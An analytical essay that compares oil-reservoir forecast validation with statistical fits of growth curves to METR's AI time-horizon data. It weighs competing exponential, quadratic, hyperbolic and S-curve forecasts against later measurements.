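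In both reservoirs, water was the hardest to predict, probably because gas production reveals little about how water moves through the rock. The M-4/4A model would have been much less reliable for sizing water-handling equipment than for estimating gas sales. But Ezekwe compares only one forecast per reservoir with the outcome. Measuring non-uniqueness would require saving several models that matched the history equally well and comparing all of their forecasts with later production.

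### The right total for partly the wrong reasons

JPT's *Assessing Production Forecast Accuracy* summarises a review by ExxonMobil engineers of the company's forecast for a field off West Africa. ExxonMobil made the forecast when it funded the project, using data from just one well and two seismic surveys, so this forecast did not come from a history-matched model either. The company expected the field to yield 104 million barrels. The field produced 99 million between 2003 and 2011, which was 5% less.

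The model predicted total oil production better than it predicted how gas and water would move through the field. The company injected gas at the top of the reservoir and water at its edges to push the oil towards the wells. Gas first reached the producing wells about when the model predicted, but then increased faster than predicted, and by late 2004 it had reached the limit of what the equipment could compress. Water arrived a few months early at one well and soon spread to another. By mid-2006, water made up 40% of the liquid produced, compared with a forecast of 30%. Seismic surveys after three years of production showed routes for gas and water that were missing from the model.

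Two other errors had the opposite effect, because the wells were more productive than expected and the reservoir held more oil. As the company learned more, it moved some of the injection, drilled a replacement well, and treated wells for mineral deposits 20 times instead of the planned nine. The final total therefore reflects both the original forecast and seven years of corrections to the plan. Judging the model by the total alone would give it too much credit, particularly if the model were to be used to decide where to inject gas next.

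The same article describes a review of 12 large ExxonMobil projects, which found that the first models of a reservoir tend to make the rock too uniform. Companies often drill their early wells in the safest places, which tend to have the best rock, and engineers then assume the rest of the field has similar rock. This could produce both faults seen in Norway, since the modeled rock is both too good and too uniform. The review recommends including different geological scenarios in the range of outcomes, which engineers can do before there is any production data to match.

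### Why so few comparisons are public

Ezekwe's survey of the petroleum literature found few papers that compared a model's predictions with actual production over an extended period. One reason is that companies treat forecasts as commercial secrets, and the Norwegian studies were possible only because a government had collected them. Another is that a useful comparison takes years. By then the engineers may have moved on, and the company may have changed the wells or the injection so much that the old forecast describes a different project. Bratvold and colleagues add that the industry has put far more effort into building probabilistic forecasts than into checking them.

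The published comparisons may also be unusually favourable, because a company has less reason to publish a forecast that failed. Ezekwe hoped that publishing such results would help the industry accept simulation as a reliable tool, and ExxonMobil's engineers were reviewing their own company's forecast, though neither fact makes the numbers wrong. The Norwegian data are less exposed to selective publication, because companies had to file their forecasts before they knew how the fields would perform.

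## Four growth curves fitted to AI time horizons

Oil companies rarely publish even one forecast from a history-matched model, let alone several for the same field. METR publishes the results of its individual test runs, so outsiders can fit other models to the data behind its trend line. The two public releases contain 41,629 runs on 170 tasks and 24,008 runs on 228 tasks, with 155 tasks in both, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the newer release in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). The curves fit the past about equally well, but their forecast dates differed by years.

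### From test results to a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable human times, it generally uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it released its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026.

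Each AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the system's successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at 12-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at five-hour tasks.

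These rates are averages over many tasks. On a single task near its horizon, a model often succeeds every time or fails every time, rather than succeeding about half the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

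Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so these estimates do not assume exponential growth.

### An exam for AI systems

Moss replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If 200 students answer 50 questions, the percentage each gets right depends partly on how hard the questions were. An item response model therefore estimates an ability for every student together with a difficulty and a "discrimination" for every question. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. With AI systems as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, the standard form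 is

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty and a its discrimination.

Moss kept the link with human time by assuming that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of a task's length. Moss also let each task be harder or easier than average for its length, and this variation was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long.

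The abilities follow a curve over time, with a random deviation for each system because systems released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss tried four shapes for the curve and left the rest of the model unchanged. Since ability is on the same scale as the logarithm of task length, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, with a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve bends upwards, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can bend either way, though here an upward bend fitted the data better. The fourth shape, a saturating curve, is S-shaped and levels off.

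The table gives the dates when each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years. Moss connects the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could take over coding.

| Ability curve | One month: mean date | 95% range | 125 years: mean date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028–May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031–Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027–Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028–Jan 2033 |
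| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027–Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028–Mar 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The curves that keep rising differ by at most ten months on when the horizon reaches one month, and by more than two and a half years on when it reaches 125 years. Growing from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. This takes nearly four years on the linear curve, which doubles about every 4.3 months, and 25 months on the quadratic curve.

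An analyst who fitted only the linear curve would report a 95% range 28 months wide for the date of the 125-year horizon. The quadratic curve's mean date falls 18 months before that range begins. The range assumes that ability grows in a straight line, so it includes uncertainty about the line's level and slope but not about the shape of growth. Moss acknowledges that the range is too narrow even if growth is linear, because the model treats the human times as exactly known.

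More than four shapes are possible. In a study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, the research organisation Epoch AI lists at least seven, including a line that bends once.

### How much the predictive score can detect

To compare the curves, Moss estimated how well each would predict results it was not fitted to. The analyst sets one result aside, fits the model to the others, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. Repeating this for every result and adding up the logarithms gives a score called ELPD-LOO (expected log pointwise predictive density, leave-one-out). Software usually approximates this score without refitting the model thousands of times. A higher score is better, and the four curves' scores differed by at most about six points.

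If the score counts each pairing of a system with a task once, 14 systems and 228 tasks give about 3,200 results. A six-point gap is then about 0.002 points per result, so the best curve typically gave the actual outcome a probability only 0.2% higher than the worst curve did. The total gap depends on which tasks METR happened to include, and a few surprising results could produce all six points. It is therefore weaker evidence for the best curve than the 400 to 1 odds that six points would imply on a simple reading.

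Tomas Korenblit, who extended Moss's model, found a clear difference when he used the same kind of score to compare three distributions for the variation in human completion times. The best distribution was 67 points ahead of the next and 122 ahead of the worst, though on a different and probably smaller set of results. Moss also computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It was 0.067 for all four curves.

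However, these scores are a weak test of the growth curve. When the analyst sets aside one result, the system's results on all its other tasks remain, and they largely determine its estimated ability whichever curve the analyst has chosen. A curve with the wrong shape therefore loses few points. A harder test, closer to real forecasting, would set aside all the results from the newest systems and measure how well each curve predicts them. The near-tie shows that the current score cannot separate the curves, but a test on later systems might. METR's results up to November 2026, which Kinniment and colleagues describe as rapid improvement, already count against a ceiling near the early-2026 level.

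Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, on which growth becomes infinite at a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data gave almost no information about it, just as the gauge in the example of the two streams gave none about the difference between their flows. A singularity date taken from this model would mostly reflect the prior.

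### Older systems and a bend in 2024

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss had used only the newer release, which starts with GPT-4 in 2023. Kwa thought some of the curves were unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best.

Moss then refitted all four curves to the two releases combined. The gap between best and worst shrank to about three points, and the Brier score was 0.064. The older data did not help tell the curves apart, at least by this measure. They did show a bend in the trend, which Moss said is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. This misfit is visible but barely affected the scores, which is further evidence that the scores are insensitive to the curve's shape. Moss argued that leaving out the early systems was probably better anyway,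 since the bend comes at about the point where the newer release begins.

Korenblit fitted a line with one bend, which fit best with the bend in early 2024. Stacking, a procedure that aims for the mixture of models that best predicts unseen results, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win".

The bend matters because even someone committed to exponential growth has to decide which years to include. METR's own estimates vary with that choice:

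| Systems included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the top row uses their old horizons in both columns.)

METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The horizon would have to double five more times to reach a month of human work, about 167 hours. That would happen in the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, or in early 2027 if each takes 89 days. The choice of starting year therefore changes the date by about 17 months, more than the choice among Moss's three rising curves does.

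Which rate is the better guide depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon after the January release, suggests that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If so, growth should slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The essay forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but notes that AI tools might speed up research enough to prevent it. Past horizons can't show which account is right, because both give the same curve up to the end of 2025.

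### A hyperbola that seemed to fit better

In 2025, after METR had added GPT-5 to its chart, a commentator argued online that time horizons were growing hyperbolically. The proposed curve was

H = C / (T − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, t the date and T the date of a singularity, at which the horizon becomes infinite. The exponent q sets how abruptly this happens. With q = 1, the curve's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and the singularity fell in November 2025. With q = 2 it fell in May 2026, and with q = 3 in November 2026.

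Another commentator read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons, but the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms. It then compared both curves on their errors in the horizons. Either fitting method is legitimate, but they weight the data differently. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for a horizon of two seconds as for one of two hours. On the original scale, nearly all of the score comes from the few newest systems. The comparison therefore judged the exponential mainly on those systems, even though the code had fitted it by a method that gives them no extra weight.

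When both curves were fitted to the horizons themselves, the exponential's total error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, about half the error of the hyperbola with q = 2 (0.21). The hyperbola fitted the logarithms of the horizons far worse than the exponential did. The first commentator accepted the correction and added it to the original post. METR's 2025 paper, which used data up to March of that year, had also found that a hyperbola fitted worse than an exponential.

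After the correction, the data no longer supported a hyperbola, but the exponential was not the only curve that fit. The second commentator also fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. It was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the past but rose much faster afterwards. An S-shaped curve had a lower error than either, as expected from its extra parameter, and predicted much slower growth.

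The earliest predicted singularity did not happen. The horizon should have become infinite in November 2025, but METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published a month later, was just under five hours. The later dates are harder to test with METR's tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so they cannot distinguish a horizon of several weeks from an infinite one.

### Twelve hours, or perhaps seven

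The points on METR's chart are estimates from a fitted model, unlike the measured pressures and flows that an oil engineer matches a model to. Anyone who draws a curve through the points is therefore fitting a second model to the output of the first. In March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which reports how much the estimates change when the first model changes.

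METR had just corrected a mistake of this kind. Its software had penalized steep success curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Barry focused on this system because it was closest to the limit of METR's tasks, where assumptions matter most.

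Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly at the other end, where there are few long tasks to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length and gives a higher estimated horizon.

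| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The noise correction deals with errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks METR lists as longest are probably shorter, on average, than listed, because overestimated tasks are more likely to reach the top of the list. To estimate the effect, Barry added noise to the human times in steps, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated beyond the data to zero noise. He could not rule out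 a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

Almost all of the fall on private tasks came from excluding a handful of public ones. On a task about training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspected that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

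Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the gap between the highest and lowest figures equals about five months of progress. An error shared equally by every system would not affect the choice among Moss's curves. But Barry found that noise in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. An error that raises only the newest points makes growth look faster at the end, as it would on a quadratic curve but not on a straight line.

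Barry also tested the alternatives on tasks that had not been used to fit them. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems made the best predictions, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. That is a reason to prefer the lower figure, but Barry still thought the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Disagreement at 80%

Horizon estimates at higher success rates depend more on the choice of model. Moss distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly drawn task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. It is also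 more useful to someone about to give a system a new task.

For the newest system that METR staff compared, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was about 5 minutes. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by calculating the typical horizon. METR staff objected that their curve uses the results of all tasks at each length, including hard ones, so it is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that the method calculates the marginal horizon either.

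Barry had built a similar Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent systems were twice as long as METR's. Barry thought the difference probably arose because Moss had pooled tasks timed on people with tasks whose lengths experts had guessed. Errors in the guesses then look like real variation in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. This seems right, but better human times are needed to tell how much of the gap it explains. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its 80% figures were "kind of an afterthought" and that a more flexible curve would suit them better.

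The choice between the typical and marginal definitions affects forecasts less than you might expect from a twentyfold gap. On Moss's linear curve, switching from the typical to the marginal definition moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. On the quadratic curve, the date shifts by 11 months.

### Steps of unequal size

A spline, the kind of flexible curve METR had in mind, joins several smooth pieces and can bend where needed to fit the data. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each system, without success. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 systems in their data, assuming that the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI is the same for every system.

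The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their two models by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, though the gains came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The three methods nearly agreed for the most capable systems, so the spline does little to resolve how long those systems' time horizons were.

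The early part of the newer trend is unstable, partly because difficulty hardly changes with task length there, so a small change in the measured success rate moves the horizon a long way. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and another version's fell from 5.4 to 3.5. These lower starting values, together with higher values for newer systems such as GPT-5, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

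There is also less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because a system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, METR's usual kind of model would predict that a system would always succeed or always fail in about 60% of its sets of attempts at a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of them, so an eighth attempt at a task that a system has already failed seven times adds very little evidence.

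METR's tasks stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. Suppose each doubling of length adds only half as much difficulty for tasks longer than a month. On Moss's linear curve, going from a one-month horizon to 125 years would then take 23 months instead of 46. A forecast of when AI will reach a very long horizon could therefore be off by nearly two years even if it predicted the growth of AI ability exactly, because no test so far has measured how hard such long tasks are.

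### How steady is the doubling time?

ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time, although the horizons themselves are less certain. In the same check, allowing for uncertain human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Counting the people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because many of them would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Barry's noise correction lowers the newest horizons, so it is unclear whether METR's figures are too high or too low overall.

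Other choices affect the doubling time far more. It falls by more than half when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019, and a different definition of the horizon can change it even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people who attempted METR's tasks, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

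Part of the difference comes from geometry. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way, and if they become parallel, they no longer cross. A horizon defined by this crossing point can therefore become infinite while the system's success rate on every task improves only gradually.

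## A forecast that AI progress would level off, tested on later data

METR's data were not enough to determine which growth curve is right, but each new AI system that METR tests can provide evidence against some of the curves. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in time horizons might soon stop. They gave dates, so anyone can check their curves against later systems.

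### One S-curve, then a product of two

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems in METR's data, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had tried such a curve and reported that its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, then eight months in the past.

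A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so the date of the turning point implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in early June, which puts its ceiling between three and four hours.

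Their second model separates two sources of progress. Base capability comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning comes from training a system to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies them:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply base and reasoning because reasoning cannot exist without a strong base model and makes such a model much more useful. Their fit put the turning point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, growth in base capability had been slowing for a year while reasoning kept the total rising.

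The same measurements gave two final turning points exactly a year apart, depending on the model. The later one fell more than six months after the last system in the data. Its date depended heavily on the assumption that reasoning follows a logistic curve, because the ceiling of such a curve is hard to estimate from early data.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which any number of equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together. Before the first turning point, the product grows exponentially. As each curve flattens, the growth rate falls by that curve's share. With three curves, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first, then about 7-fold, then a little under 3-fold. After the last turning point, it can grow by a factor of four at most. Someone looking at the data partway through would see steep growth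 and no ceiling, even though every curve has one.

In the theorem, however, growth can only slow down, while METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because it adds a curve for reasoning partway through and allows that curve to be steeper. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless a third technology brings another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that the data cannot show whether one is coming. The general idea that progress follows a series of S-curves is very hard to refute, since a new curve can explain any further growth, but later data could refute the version with two curves and fixed dates.

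The paper does not present its forecast as a firm prediction. Its stated goal is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. But it also says that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, a much stronger claim that depends on how the curves were fitted.

### Minutes or logarithms

METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted their plain S-curve to the horizons themselves. The proponent of a hyperbola had mixed up the same two methods a few months earlier, and three systems are enough to show how much the choice matters. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. Suppose a curve passes 25% below each of the three:

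| System | Horizon (minutes) | Squared error, minutes | Squared error, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0.083 |
| o3 | 92 | 529 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 1,173 | 0.083 |

The three misses count equally on the logarithmic scale. When they are measured in minutes, GPT-5 accounts for 69% of the total penalty and GPT-4 for less than a tenth of a percent. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at 8 minutes, double the actual figure, would receive about the same penalty as one that missed GPT-5's by 3%. Data from 2019 to 2023 therefore hardly affect a fit in minutes, and the S-curve's turning point is determined almost entirely by the last few systems.

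Between o3 and GPT-5, which fall on either side of the forecast's supposed turning point, the time horizon rose by 45 minutes in 113 days. At a constant percentage rate, that is a doubling time of 197 days, almost the same as METR's long-run estimate of 196. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls to half its starting value by the turning point. These two systems show no such fall, although two data points are weak evidence about a growth rate.

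The paper compares the fits by their average squared error, which must be in squared minutes, since the horizons were at most a few hours.

| Curve | What the fit was matched to | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain S-curve | Horizons | 27 |
| Product of S-curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Product of flexible curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
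| Product of exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

The plain S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but only the plain S-curve was fitted by minimising the error that the table uses to rank the models. The last row shows how misleading the ranking can be. The product of exponentials becomes METR's exponential if its reasoning term is set to zero, so it should do at least as well when fitted by the same method, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential.

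Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. In the dispute over the hyperbola, refitting the exponential to the horizons cut its error about twelvefold. A refit would also reduce the error of 340 here, though the S-curve might still have a lower error because it has a third parameter to adjust. The S-curve's low error is therefore poor evidence that growth was levelling off.

### What METR measured next

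On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a result that contradicted the plain S-curve. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, to its chart with a horizon of just under five hours, well above the curve's ceiling of three to four hours.

The forecast from the product of S-curves took longer to test. Ge and colleagues wrote that it would stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then fall behind. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5 onwards, they would have reached about 7 hours by that date. Both the base curve and the reasoning curve would by then have been past half their ceilings, so neither could double again, and their product, the predicted horizon, had to stay below 30 hours. The base curve would also have been nearly flat, which makes a ceiling of around 15 hours more likely.

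| System | 50% time horizon | Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 4.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | About a work week | 12 hours |

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because METR's estimates for the newest systems had become much noisier. The raw results are easier to trust. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and it solved four of those 14 reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

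Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, with more open-ended and much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or about 40 hours. That is longer than any horizon the product of S-curves could have reached.

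The level is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If people could do the longest tasks much faster than METR thinks, 40 hours might really be 20. But an error that affects all the long tasks equally would not produce a 3.6-month doubling time. The curves had predicted that growth would be fading by now, and a plateau starting in mid-2026 does not fit these results.

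The slower exponential, with a doubling time of 196 days, would also have been too low. It would have put the horizon in November at about 12 hours, less than a third of what METR found. Ge and colleagues were right that the existing forecast was fragile, but it turned out to be too low. The range Cotra gave in January had a work week at the top, and by March Cotra expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

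### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also includes tasks with no automatic check. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

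AI systems are also getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

The difference may arise because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were mostly about programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up. An S-curve for reasoning might still describe progress on some of that work, even though it failed on METR's software tasks.

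### Shorter horizons at OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which includes figures on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

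A success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours for this work. That is far shorter than a work week, though the figures may not come from the same AI system.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam compared horizons at 80% success, where the gap is wider. He used the OpenAI figures and the safety report for one of Google's models. The benchmark horizons in his comparison are estimates, not METR's own measurements, and come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal gives the in-company horizons, and multiplying those by Naam's ratios gives the benchmark horizons.

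| Company | 80% horizon on in-company work | Ratio | Implied benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

Naam also found that OpenAI's in-company horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that Naam used, similarly reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

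OpenAI had sounded more optimistic in September, when it announced in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible because a system can complete some tasks of several days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours, especially if the long tasks are well defined and the short ones are not.

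### How much of the gap is real

METR expected such a gap because it had found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The two measures are also based on different people. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project before. If a company's researchers estimate how long a task would take them, they will give a shorter time because they already know the code. A job that takes a newcomer two hours and a regular employee 30 minutes would count as a two-hour task for METR and a 30-minute task for the company. An AI system that could just manage that job would appear to have a horizon four times shorter at the company.

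Critics of Naam pointed out that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that lies elsewhere. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR typically finds, these impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If 20% are impossible, no agent can exceed 80%. Comparing horizons at 50% is therefore safer, and the gap is smaller there but still large.

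Another objection was that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Converting it into an 80% horizon adds conversion errors to the errors in METR's own 80% estimates. Critics also suggested that Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use of AI, might be far ahead of both companies. Such a lead cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compared results inside each company with benchmark estimates for the same models. It could still matter for how fast AI research is speeding up, and METR estimated in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

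These replies explain much of the difference in level, but less of the slower growth. Including impossible tasks, or timing experienced employees who work faster, would shorten the horizon in both June and October. METR had also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, so it would be surprising if the slower growth inside OpenAI lasted.

It may not last, since four months is barely more than one doubling on METR's trend. The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If a typical three-hour task in October was harder than one in June, the agents could have improved a good deal without a much longer horizon. Faisal also reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, benchmark horizons grow by a factor of about 2.2 from June to October,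 so a gap measured against that trend could have tripled only if in-company horizons had shrunk. The comparison was probably with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which horizons grow faster and faster.

### A ceiling on what?

METR's later results rule out the plain S-curve's ceiling of three to four hours, and they are strong evidence against a plateau starting in mid-2026. Both conclusions are about 50% horizons on software tasks that a computer can score. A ceiling of several thousand hours on the same tasks would still fit everything METR has measured.

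A slow exponential, a straight line and an S-curve could probably all fit the four months of data on research inside OpenAI. The slow growth in that data weakens any forecast that applies METR's trend to the automation of AI research. It doesn't support Ge and colleagues' curve, because they made no forecast for that work.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has one. Analysts can at least use hours of human work to compare growth rates on the same set of tasks, but they can't do this with METR's grades for evaluation design. The move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" took about a year, but it has no doubling time, and nobody can fit an exponential or an S-curve to it.

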